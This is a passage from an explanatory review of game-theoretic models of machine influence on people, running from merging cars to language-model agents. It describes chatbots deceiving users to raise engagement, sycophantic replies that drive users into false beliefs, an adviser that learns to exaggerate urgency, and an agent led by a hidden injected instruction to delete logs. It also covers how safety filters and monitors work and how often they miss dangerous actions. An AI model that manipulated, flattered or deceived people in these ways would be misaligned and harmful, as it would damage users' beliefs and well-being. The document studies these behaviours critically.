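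*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding a robot partly for the person's satisfaction, which depends on hidden states such as trust and expectations. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that a robot might sometimes aim to exceed low expectations, because a pleasant surprise makes people more satisfied. The same reward would give the robot a reason to keep expectations low. They acknowledge that any robot able to improve a person's state of mind can also manipulate it. They argue for modelling the influence openly, because designers can't limit how fast a robot changes people's trust if the model leaves trust out.

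### Whose preferences should judge the outcome

If the cars did make the driver patient, whether this was good for the driver depends on which preferences we use to judge it. In the last row of the table, we assume that the driver would have become slightly more patient without the cars.

| Preferences used | Delay cost | Cost of going | Cost of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 | 2 | 5 |
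| Later | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Uninfluenced | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Yielding leaves the driver better off judged by the later preferences and worse off judged by the other two. More data about the driver would not resolve this, because we could know all three delay costs exactly and still disagree about which one should count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers and find a serious problem with each:

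| Standard for judging the machine | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards the machine for making people easier to please |
| Final preferences | Lets the machine change the judge before the verdict |
| Initial preferences | Can lock people into old wishes, or into lives they come to dislike |
| Preferences people would have had without the machine | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward influence |
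| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Preferences at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One privileged set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set of preferences the person might come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The problem with serving a person's initial preferences may be the least obvious. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there while he is miserable, so it changes his later wishes even though it ignores them.

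Under the last standard in the table, a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might reach. This standard would rule out making the driver patient, because the still-impatient driver objects. It also requires defining inaction, which is awkward for a car already on the road that has to do something when its lane ends. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* involves a similar choice of baseline.

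Carroll and colleagues also argue that the mathematics can't settle the choice. In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them but wants more once he becomes a believer. In another, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She doesn't want the nudge, but is glad of it once she has more energy. Most people would probably want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. But the two models have identical rewards and transitions, so any rule that uses only those numbers has to treat both cases alike.

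One could object that a fuller model would show how Bob's change differs from Diana's. Carroll and colleagues accept that the models omit relevant facts, but doubt that designers could include everything that matters in every setting.

The reply is stronger in a narrow setting like driving, where recording whether the driver's beliefs were true would be enough to distinguish the feints from growing patience.

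### Limiting the influence instead

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how a machine may change people while it pursues an estimate of their well-being, rather than trying to find one correct standard. Their model treats a person's preferences $\theta_t$ and beliefs $b_t$ as separate hidden states. It also separates the machine's actions from how designers have chosen to present information and options.

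One of their limits concerns beliefs. If $\mathcal{E}(b_t)$ measures the factual error in a belief that shapes the person's preferences, the machine must not be expected to increase it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t).$$

This limit, applied to the driver's estimate of the crash probability, would forbid the feints, which raise the estimate from a correct 0.02 to 0.08. Another limit caps how far and how fast preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy. If the driver's delay cost would have fallen to 3 without the cars, a machine that lowers it to 1 has moved it by 2, which would exceed a cap of 1.

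The proposal also includes a test of whether people would endorse the whole course of events, judging by their final preferences. The patient driver probably would, because the machine has changed the preferences the driver would judge by. This test therefore protects people only when combined with the other limits.

Kanwal and Tran propose that a machine unsure of what a person wants should favour keeping that person's options open. They suggest measuring this by how strongly the person's actions affect what happens next, which would give the model a term for the person's influence over the outcome. If the driver can go or yield and that choice decides who passes first, the choice carries up to one bit of information about the outcome. It carries none if the car blocks the lane, even though the patient driver's cost is the same in both cases.

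The proposal is a sketch without experiments. It leaves open how to measure each quantity, where to set the caps and which baseline to use. A baseline of no intervention, for example, would be a poor choice for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction. The machine also has to infer both hidden states from behaviour, feedback and language, so it faces the same identification problem. If its estimator attributes the effect of the feints to growing patience, the limit on false beliefs will not prevent the feints.

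### When fixed preferences are accurate enough

A model of a single merge may not need to let the driver's preferences change. A driver's dislike of delay probably changes little in five seconds, and a model that holds it fixed has fewer unknowns to estimate. Such a model is also easier to prove wrong, because a model whose preferences can be changed at every step can fit any behaviour and so predicts nothing. Mun and colleagues accept that fixed models of people "may be sufficient for one-shot interactions", and Kanwal and Tran say that simpler models may be enough for systems whose influence is limited and brief.

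This defence weakens when encounters repeat, even if each one is short. Suppose every encounter lowers the delay cost by 0.1. A model that keeps the cost fixed within each encounter will be almost exactly right every time. The driver will still go in the thirtieth encounter, when the delay cost is 2.1, but will begin to yield soon afterwards. An engineer who watches only the driver's actions would see no change for 30 encounters and then a sudden one, and might look for the cause in whatever the car had just done.

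The defence also covers preferences only. A feint takes about a second, so a car can mislead a driver well within a single merge.

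## Applying the driving models to language-model agents

A language-model agent can mislead someone as quickly as a feinting car can, but it does so with sentences, which have no position or speed. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, work out how the driving models might apply to such agents. In one of their examples, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to pour the kernels into a bowl and microwave it. Nothing in the conversation is offensive or false, but the advice could start a fire if the child picks a metal bowl.

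### The parts of the game, one by one

| Part of the game | Merging car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions, headings and speeds | The conversation, the person's situation and what the person believes |
| Machine's action | Steering and acceleration | Sentences, or tool calls such as purchases |
| Person's action | Steering and acceleration | Replies, ratings and anything the person does afterwards |
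| How actions change the state | Known vehicle physics | Largely unknown human reactions |
| Time | Seconds | Minutes to weeks |
| Harm | A collision | Anything from an overdrawn account to lasting distress |

In Bajcsy and Fisac's model, the outside world $s_t$ and the person's beliefs and intentions $z_t^P$ each have their own equation:

$$s_{t+1} = f^s(s_t, u_t^M, u_t^P), \qquad z_{t+1}^P = f^P(z_t^P, u_t^M, u_t^P, o_t^P),$$

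where $o_t^P$ is whatever the person notices outside the conversation. The machine sees neither $s_t$ nor $z_t^P$ directly. It has only an internal summary of the exchange so far, which it updates after every message.

An agent that only gives advice has no direct effect on the outside world. In the two-term gradient that Sadigh and colleagues' planner follows, the direct term is therefore zero for an adviser, apart from any penalty for talking, leaving only the influence term. A car can still get home if its planner leaves out its influence on other drivers, but without the influence term an adviser would have nothing to plan.

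This makes errors about people more serious. A planner for a merge can predict the car's own motion accurately and has to guess only what the human driver will do. When a chatbot gives financial advice, even the first step of the prediction is a guess, and the loss may appear weeks later, after the person has talked to friends and read the news. The person's preferences may also have changed by then.

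A car's sensors can detect a collision. Bajcsy and Fisac also count financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm as failures, and they point out that a chatbot may not detect how a racist remark affects the reader.

### What fails and what carries over

The iterative linear-quadratic method relies on small changes having small effects. If the car edges over a little further, the driver brakes a little harder, and the solver can use that slope. A language-model agent's messages don't meet this condition, because there is no sentence a tenth of the way from "use a bowl" to "use a glass bowl", and adding a single word can reverse what the person does.

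Linearisation works inside a language model. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) treats the model's successive layers as time steps and approximates each layer with a matrix. It then uses the Riccati recursion for a single controller to find small adjustments that push the model's internal activity towards a target. In one eight-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12%. But this control problem has only one player and contains no equation for how a reader responds to the resulting text.

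The small action sets of the driving models also don't carry over to language-model agents. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) notes that equilibrium concepts typically rely on optimising over well-defined sets of strategies. In a driving model, a solver can compare "merge" with "wait", or search a grid of steering angles. Meta's Llama 3 models build text from 128,256 word pieces, called tokens, which gives about $10^{255}$ possible messages of 50 tokens. Engineers therefore have to restrict the options, for example by allowing only a fixed list of tool calls or only the most likely next words.

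The LQ game's assumption that the players' cost functions are common knowledge also fails for language-model agents. A chatbot user rarely knows what the company trained the model to do, and the model has to infer what the user wants from a few lines of text.

The more general ideas from the driving models still apply. The chatbot can plan through the child's reaction by predicting what might follow from "use a bowl" and saying "use a glass bowl" instead. It can use feedback by reading each reply before it writes the next message, whereas a sequence of messages written in advance is an open-loop plan. It can also treat the bowl's material as a hidden state and ask about it, which is a much safer probe than edging towards the lane line.

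All three need some model of how the person reacts. An engineer who can't write down the person's cost function can instead plan for the worst reaction that seems possible.

### Safety games

A safety game does this. Let $\ell(x)$ measure how far the state $x$ is from failure, such as the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, with negative values meaning that failure has occurred. The value of a state is the smallest margin the machine can guarantee from there on:

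$$V(x) = \max_{\pi^M} \min_{\pi^P} \min_{t} \ell(x_t).$$

If $V(x)$ is at least zero, the machine has a policy that avoids failure whatever the person does, within limits the engineer sets. The solver can work backwards, as in other dynamic games:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ \ell(x),\ \max_{u^M} \min_{u^P \in \mathcal{U}^P(x)} V\big(f(x, u^M, u^P)\big) \Big\}.$$

The set $\mathcal{U}^P(x)$ contains every action the machine treats as possible for the person in state $x$. The value doesn't add up over time as an ordinary cost does, so a quick journey can't make up for a crash on the way.

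The machine plans as if the person wanted to crash. Nobody believes this, but a plan that works against such an opponent also works for every milder reaction. The assumption also simplifies the problem. One player maximises what the other minimises, so a single value function is enough, and the machine can compute its plan from what the person might do, without a model of what the person wants.

The difficulty moves into the set $\mathcal{U}^P$, as the popcorn example shows:

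| The chatbot's advice | If the child might do anything | If the child follows explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Use a bowl" | Possible fire | Possible fire |
| "Use a glass bowl" | Possible fire | No fire |
| "Don't use the microwave" | Possible fire | No fire |

If the child might do anything, every reply is equally unsafe, including a refusal to help. The chatbot's reply matters in this game only if it rules out some of the things the child might otherwise do.

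*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) builds that effect into a safety game for robots. In its simulation, a robot arm and a human arm reach for two mugs and two bottles on a table, and neither knows which object the other is reaching for. A prediction model takes the robot's plan for the next two seconds and produces several ways the human arm might move, each with a probability. The robot discards the least likely movements and plans against the worst of the rest. Its beliefs about the person are part of the state, so it can also plan for what it will learn.

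The researchers ran each controller 1,000 times. The table compares their controller with one that has no safety mechanism and one that plans for every movement the human arm could physically make.

| | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Any possible movement | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Movements predicted from the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

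When the robot reached for a bottle early, the simulated person often switched to a mug, which kept their arms out of each other's way. There were at most five more collisions in 1,000 runs, which could be due to chance. The collision rate stayed at 1.8% when the person never changed their mind, but rose to 3.8% when the person always went for the object the robot seemed to be reaching for. The robot had ruled out some of that person's movements as too unlikely.

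No people took part. The researchers programmed the simulated person to avoid the kind of object the robot was reaching for, and trained the prediction model on the same behaviour.

### The proposal for conversation

Bajcsy and Fisac had published the conversational version a few months earlier. They separate a person's values, which a machine should serve as well as it can, from needs, which it must never violate. They leave values to ordinary training and use the safety game to protect needs.

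They suggest four ways for a machine to learn those needs. Designers can write down universal rules. The machine can draw on common sense, such as the fact that people need to avoid being electrocuted. Users can state individual needs, such as a severe allergy. The machine might also infer unstated needs, for instance when a topic seems to distress someone because of past trauma.

A machine that always played the safety game would be safe, they write, but "likely overcautious", and of little use to anyone. They therefore propose a safety filter with three parts:

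- a fallback policy that aims only to avoid failure;
- a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still keep the person safe after the main model's proposed action;
- a rule that lets the action through if it passes the check and replaces it if it doesn't.

They prove that the filter prevents failure whatever the main model proposes, provided that the monitor is accurate, the starting point is safe, and the person stays within the set of behaviours the machine treats as possible. "Failure" here means only what the machine recognises as failure. If it can't detect that a remark has hurt someone, the guarantee doesn't cover that harm.

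### The guardrail experiments

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for language-model agents in *From Refusal to Recovery* and tested it in simulation. They fine-tuned a small language model, with one billion parameters, to estimate the safety value of each action and find a safe alternative. The model learned by trial and error in the simulator.

Their version has no opponent. The machine still maximises the smallest margin over time, but in a fixed environment, which may include one simulated person with fixed habits. This makes it a safety problem with a single decision-maker, so the results don't test planning against the worst human behaviour.

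In the first experiment, the agent drove the car itself. It read a text description of a track with two obstacles and chose every half-second whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car moved at a constant 10 metres per second, so it covered five metres between decisions and couldn't stop.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
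| One-step method, trained on the correct actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step method, trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Pandya and colleagues treat the 44.4% method as the realistic comparison because designers won't usually have a list of correct actions. But the gap between that method and the guardrail, at 77.3%, comes mostly from the quality of the training signal. The guardrail learned from real outcomes in the simulator, while the weaker method learned from another language model's opinion about whether each action was safe. When the one-step method learned from correct actions, it did better than the guardrail, although a controller that had looked ahead supplied those actions.

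A further test gives better evidence for looking ahead. Other language models drove, and a guardrail stepped in when it detected danger. The look-ahead guardrail raised the success rate more than any alternative, and the same guardrail worked for three driving models of different sizes. A monitor that checked only the next step hardly helped, even with the well-trained one-step method as its fallback, because it raised the alarm when it was too late to turn. A monitor that halted the simulation had the fewest failures, but a car moving at that speed cannot stop instantly.

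The guardrail was too optimistic about its own abilities. Among actions from which its fallback went on to fail, it flagged only 56%.

In a shopping experiment, the agent had up to five chances to remove items from an online cart before checkout. The guardrail kept the total under $50 for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the untrained version of the same small model and seven for the much larger GPT-4o. Eight carts are too few to show whether the three differ in performance, and any total under $50 counted as success, whether or not the cart still held what the shopper needed.

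### Advising a simulated driver

The last experiment is the closest to conversation. The agent could no longer steer and instead wrote a short piece of advice. Another language model, playing the driver, read the advice and chose the action. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed only advice that sounded very urgent, and otherwise picked a different action from the one recommended.

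The adviser chose each word by combining the original model's scores for possible words with the learned safety values, which kept the text readable. The researchers first had it give advice at every step and compared it with the same small model before safety training.

| Driver | Success before training | Success after training | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 82.4% | 84.9% | 16.6% | 15.1% |
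| Heeds only urgent advice | 42.9% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 46.5% |

The adviser didn't have to work out where to steer, because the researchers put the correct action in its prompt, taking it from the controller that had succeeded in 85.2% of runs in the first experiment. This left little room for training to improve results with the ordinary driver. The researchers also told the adviser that the second driver would listen only to urgent advice. The experiment therefore tests whether training helps a model apply a persuasion tactic it already knows about, and training did help with the second driver.

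In a second set of runs, the adviser spoke only when the monitor classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. The ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% alone to 64.2% with this help, and the rate for the driver who needed urgency rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The adviser still spoke at 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the other. Both drivers succeeded much less often than with constant advice, perhaps because the monitor missed many dangerous actions.

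With the driver who needed urgency, the trained adviser stressed the danger of the obstacle and wrote the recommended action in capitals. That may be the right way to talk to someone who is about to crash. But the safety measure was the distance to obstacles and to the edge of the track, so a calm, accurate warning scores the same as a wild exaggeration if both produce the same steering.

An adviser that sends a message at every step even gains by exaggerating. Driving the full 90 metres takes at least 18 steps, or nine seconds. This driver departs from any advice that doesn't sound urgent, so the adviser does best if it makes all 18 messages urgent, including those on an empty stretch of track. The simulated driver sees only the current message, so repetition doesn't weaken the warnings. But urgency carries no information when every message is urgent, and real drivers would probably start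 to discount it, as people learned to discount the assertive cars in the experiments of Sagheb and colleagues.

Pandya's thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), includes this line of work. It covers influence within single interactions and leaves repeated interactions to future research. The failure measure would count exaggeration only if it included a term for false beliefs and the simulated driver had beliefs that the adviser could distort.

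### When the follower is software

Researchers have also applied Stackelberg games to language models, but usually with software as the follower. In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026), a controller leads by setting a quality target $q$ and a subsidy $\alpha$. A second program, the follower, then chooses how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed a prompt to write and how many tools to use. If an action $a$ costs $T(a)$, the follower's objective includes only $(1-\alpha)T(a)$, so a higher subsidy makes expensive actions more attractive. The subsidy works like the shop's discount in a reverse Stackelberg game.

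In a test of 300 turns on real models, the selected controller used 17.4% fewer tokens than a cautious baseline, with no detectable loss of quality. But the simulator Wang used to develop it predicted quality poorly, with a correlation of only 0.028 between simulated and real quality across 630 records. Wang therefore restricted the controller to actions that had worked in practice, and presents the result as a promising setting, not a proven equilibrium.

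Other models use the leader-follower structure for training. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leader writes an answer and the follower tries to improve it. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) also fine-tunes two language models, and the payoff is how much five models of human preferences disagree about the language models' answers. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), the leader writes a message and the follower decides what to do about it. The paper applies this to spearphishing, in which a fraudster writes to a particular victim, but a language model plays the victim.

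A software follower is much easier to study than a person. Unlike a chatbot user, it can be run thousands of times from the same starting point, keeps the same habits until somebody changes the program, and isn't wronged when a leader deceives it or wastes its money.

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes Stackelberg models with people as followers, in which language-model agents anticipate how the public will respond, but it doesn't solve any. Its experiments simulate the public with 200 language models based on Reddit users. After 80 agents had argued against capitalism for 50 rounds, 35.2% of the simulated users opposed it, compared with 2.0% without the agents. The same number of agents arguing against feminism raised opposition to it by only half a percentage point. These results show only how language models influence each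 other in one simulation.

Software also allows firmer guarantees. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to change files. They estimate from logs where each tool call leads, then work backwards to bound the chance of irreversible harm. Their calculation reverses the roles in Bajcsy and Fisac's game, since the agent may do the worst thing its filter permits and the environment simply responds.

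Baheri and Wei tested a filter of this kind on seven agents in a simulated file system, where about a quarter of the episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete important logs. Without the filter, the worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of episodes. With it, no agent caused harm in 1,050 episodes. The guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't adapt to the agent, which is reasonable for a file system, since "delete" has the same effect whoever issues it. But a person responds differently to an adviser who has been wrong before. Baheri and Wei also assume that the agent can always stop safely by handing over to a human, which the moving car could not do.

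### The case for safety games and the objections

Supporters point out that the harm depends on what people do with a model's output. A filter that screens for offensive text will pass "use a bowl", and refusing to answer can also be dangerous if the person is already in trouble. A safety filter addresses both problems by predicting several steps ahead and supplying an alternative. It can also stay in place when a company replaces the underlying model. Bajcsy and Fisac add that such filters should improve as AI does, because more capable models should be better at predicting what people might do.

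They also argue that planning for every plausible reaction protects people whose behaviour is rare in the training data. A system tuned to the average user might not plan for the child with the metal bowl.

One objection is that planning for the worst case is too pessimistic for conversation. For the robot arms, planning against any possible movement added only 0.7 seconds. But a human arm can exert only so much force, and nothing similar limits what someone might do after reading a sentence. Supporters of worst-case planning would use language models to narrow the possibilities to plausible ones, as the prediction model did for the robots. This helps, but the guarantee then depends on the predictions, which can be wrong, as they were for the person who always reached for the robot's object.

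Narrowing the set also weakens a defence against manipulation. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that somebody could use models of human reactions to exploit people, but they note that a safety game's predictions are harder to exploit because the game doesn't need to know which reactions are likely. That is true if the game considers every plausible reaction equally. A model that predicts how each message changes a person's likely behaviour is much more useful to a manipulator.

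Dependence on simulators may be the most immediate problem. Pandya and colleagues say their method needs simulators with reliable safety outcomes, which many uses of AI agents lack. Driving simulators are based on physics, but a simulated chatbot user is usually another language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites studies in which role-playing models were more predictable and cooperative than people. According to *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), earlier comparisons found that tests with simulated users poorly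 estimate how an agent performs with real ones.

A safety game doesn't need an accurate picture of the average user, so supporters could ask the simulator for a wide range of reactions instead. But unusually cooperative simulated users are a particular problem for that plan, because the game most needs examples of people who misunderstand, ignore or resent the advice. Tests with real users could show which reactions the simulator leaves out, but the guardrail experiments didn't include any real users.

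The remaining objection concerns harms that nobody has defined. Distance to an obstacle and money left in a budget can be measured, but it is hard to say how many steps a conversation is from psychological harm, or who should decide. Supporters can begin with harms that are easy to recognise. When Bajcsy and Fisac gave GPT-4 the popcorn conversation, it produced a warning that the bowl might not be safe in a microwave, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. That approach could prevent many accidents without settling the harder cases. But a filter that guards only against measurable harms does not stop the agent from causing others, and it may even encourage them when pressure or exaggeration is the easiest way to keep someone safe.

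## Persuasion in conversation: a solvable model and evidence from chatbot users

An adviser may exaggerate to keep someone safe, but it may also exaggerate for profit when nobody is in danger. A company that profits from long conversations earns more if its chatbot convinces people that they need to talk, even when they don't. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models this conflict of interest as a game simple enough to solve by hand. The game is a case of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides in advance how its messages will depend on the facts.

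### The persuasion game

The person is in a bad emotional state with probability $p$ and in a good one otherwise. The chatbot knows which, but the person doesn't. It tells the person either "you are in a bad state" or "you are in a good state", and the person then keeps talking or leaves. The chatbot's payoff is 1 if the person keeps talking and 0 if not. The person's payoff is $1-x$ for talking in a bad state, $x$ for leaving in a good state, and 0 otherwise, so they keep talking whenever they believe the probability of a bad state is at least $x$.

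Let $p = 0.3$ and $x = 0.5$. Without any messages, the person's belief stays at 0.3, so they leave.

Before any conversation starts, the developer chooses how often the chatbot says "bad" in each state. Saying it whenever it is true makes the message more credible and keeps those people talking, so the chatbot always does that. Let $q$ be the probability that it says "bad" to someone in a good state. The message works only if the person's belief after hearing it reaches the threshold:

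$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)q} \ge x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-x}{x} = \frac{3}{7}.$$

In 100 conversations, all 30 people in a bad state hear "bad", and so do 30 of the 70 in a good state. Anyone who hears it has an even chance of being in a bad state, which is just enough to keep them talking.

| Chatbot's rule | People who keep talking | Person's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
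| No messages | 0% | 0.35 |
| Always honest | 30% | 0.50 |
| Best for engagement | 60% | 0.35 |

The courteous car's occasional bluff worked in the same way.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception increases engagement without reducing the person's payoff, but this is true only compared with a chatbot that sends no messages. They treat a chatbot that always tells the truth as equivalent to a silent one. Under their own payoffs, however, the person's payoff with an honest chatbot is 0.50, which is 0.15 more than with a silent one. The deceptive rule removes that entire gain.

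### What the result depends on

Once people trust the message "bad", the chatbot would gain by sending it to everyone. People who expected that would ignore the message and leave. The 60% figure therefore requires the developer to commit to the rule, as a Stackelberg leader does. Such a commitment is fairly realistic for software. But the game also requires people to know the rule, and chatbot users can't easily find out how often the chatbot exaggerates.

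If people think the chatbot is honest when it actually says "bad" to everyone, they all keep talking, and their expected payoff drops to 0.15. If they knew the chatbot's rule for choosing messages, their expected payoff couldn't fall below 0.35, because they could always ignore the messages.

People also need to know how often they are in a bad state. If the true probability is 0.1 but the person and the developer both believe it is 0.3, the person keeps talking 49% of the time under the 3/7 rule. The person's payoff is then 0.31, but it would have been 0.45 if the chatbot had sent no messages.

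Real people have some sense of how they feel, so Pahuja and colleagues add a private feeling that is correct with probability $\alpha$. To convince even the people who feel fine, the chatbot has to multiply $q$ by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.6$, then $q$ falls from 3/7 to 2/7. They report that the person's payoff stays the same, but the payoffs they set out give 0.40, with 50% of people still talking. A feeling this unreliable wouldn't change anyone's behaviour by itself, but it protects people because the chatbot has to lie less often to stay convincing.

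The threshold $x$ never changes, so the game can't describe someone who comes to want the conversations more.

### Agreeable chatbots and careful reasoners

People can end up with false beliefs even when a chatbot isn't designed to convince them of anything in particular. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is unsure about a fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth with probability 3/5. An impartial reply passes on one of them at random. An agreeable reply gives whatever evidence, real or made up, best supports the opinion the user just voiced. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly but assumes that every reply is impartial.

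An agreeable chatbot can mislead this user just by selecting which true evidence to show. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two pieces supports it with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, so the chatbot shows supporting evidence 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. The user then becomes more confident in the false opinion, voices it more often and receives more support for it. Each supporting piece multiplies the odds the user gives the false opinion by 1.5, so a user who starts at 50% passes 99% after receiving 12 more supporting pieces than opposing ones.

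Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of agreeableness. When every reply was agreeable and the chatbot could invent evidence, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Even when only 10% of replies were agreeable, the share of users who became this sure was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot, whether or not the chatbot could invent evidence.

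They then modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be agreeable and tries to work out how agreeable it is. These users went wrong much less often. When the chatbot could invent evidence and 10% to 50% of its replies were agreeable, they still went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that could only select from true evidence misled these users more than one that could invent evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

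Bayes' rule also limits how often a warned user can become confident in a falsehood. Averaged over the levels of agreeableness the user considers possible, the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of one is at most about 1%. Even a small rate could still affect many people. Chandra and colleagues point out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar trap, in which the chatbot generates examples that fit the user's guess. A user who assumes they are a fair sample becomes more confident, but the guess is no more likely to be right than before.

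In these models, the chatbot follows the user's last opinion and the user follows the chatbot's evidence, so they influence each other without either one leading or steering towards the result.

### Transcripts from people who became delusional

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of feedback in real conversations. Nineteen people donated chat logs totaling 390,447 messages. Many of the donors belonged to a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. A common delusion was that the chatbot was sentient.

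A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers estimated how each delusional message changed the odds that later messages would be delusional. They modelled four channels of influence: person to chatbot, chatbot to person, and each party to itself. In each channel, a delusional message adds to a running total, which shrinks by a fixed proportion every turn.

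Removing the chatbot-to-person channel made the model fit much worse, which would be unexpected if the chatbots had only echoed delusions that were developing anyway. The person's effect on the chatbot was at first about four and a half times as strong as the chatbot's effect on the person, but it faded faster, with a half-life of 0.46 turns compared with 0.81. After about two turns, the chatbot's effect was larger.

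Influence lasted much longer than these half-lives suggest because new delusional messages kept adding to it. When the chatbot's accumulated influence on the person was high, it tended to stay high for about nine of the person's messages. For the person's influence on the chatbot, this persistence was detectable for only about four of the chatbot's messages. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average and persisted for 17 messages. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written.

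These results are evidence for mutual feedback and against a fixed leader, since the person tended to trigger sudden increases and the chatbot tended to sustain them. They don't show that either party was playing a best response, because the statistical model doesn't include the parties' objectives.

The study also can't establish cause. For example, if someone was sleeping badly and becoming more unwell, that could have driven both sides of the conversation. About a third of the user messages that the language model flagged as delusional were not, according to human raters. Because the participants had donated their logs after severe episodes, the results don't show how often ordinary conversations develop this way.

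### Trials of a single conversation

Randomised trials can establish cause, and the largest ones concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The average persuasive set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points.

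A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance, and GPT-4.5's advantage was 52%. This fits the idea that reacting to the person increases influence. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and probably contained more material, which may explain some of the difference.

Information about the person mattered surprisingly little. Giving the models people's initial opinions and demographic details never added more than one point to their persuasive effect, whichever method the researchers used. Driving planners estimate what a particular driver wants, but these models persuaded people almost as well without knowing much about them. The most effective instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence.

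When models made more factual claims, they also made more false ones. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, though, because a model told to make up information didn't become significantly more persuasive. In the persuasion game, by contrast, only false messages can raise engagement above 30%.

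In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since trained against it. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

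Knowing a chatbot's aim may not offer much protection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers read beforehand that a chatbot would promote certain products, and saw "Sponsored" labels on them. They still chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, which was 5.7 percentage points less than without the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the persuasion game, in which the person knows exactly what the chatbot is trying to do and is persuaded anyway. But the shoppers had no way of knowing how often the chatbot's recommendations would suit them, so the trial doesn't show that they updated their beliefs correctly.

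In the 2025 political experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Changes in moral judgements may last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations made people's judgements more lenient or stricter, depending on what the chatbot argued for, and that the effects were larger two weeks later.

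Neither study tests for the kind of fading seen among drivers, where the effect shrank as people learned to work around the car over repeated encounters. Someone who talks to a persuader once has no chance to learn this way. If the effect on them shrinks, they may have forgotten the arguments or heard better ones since.

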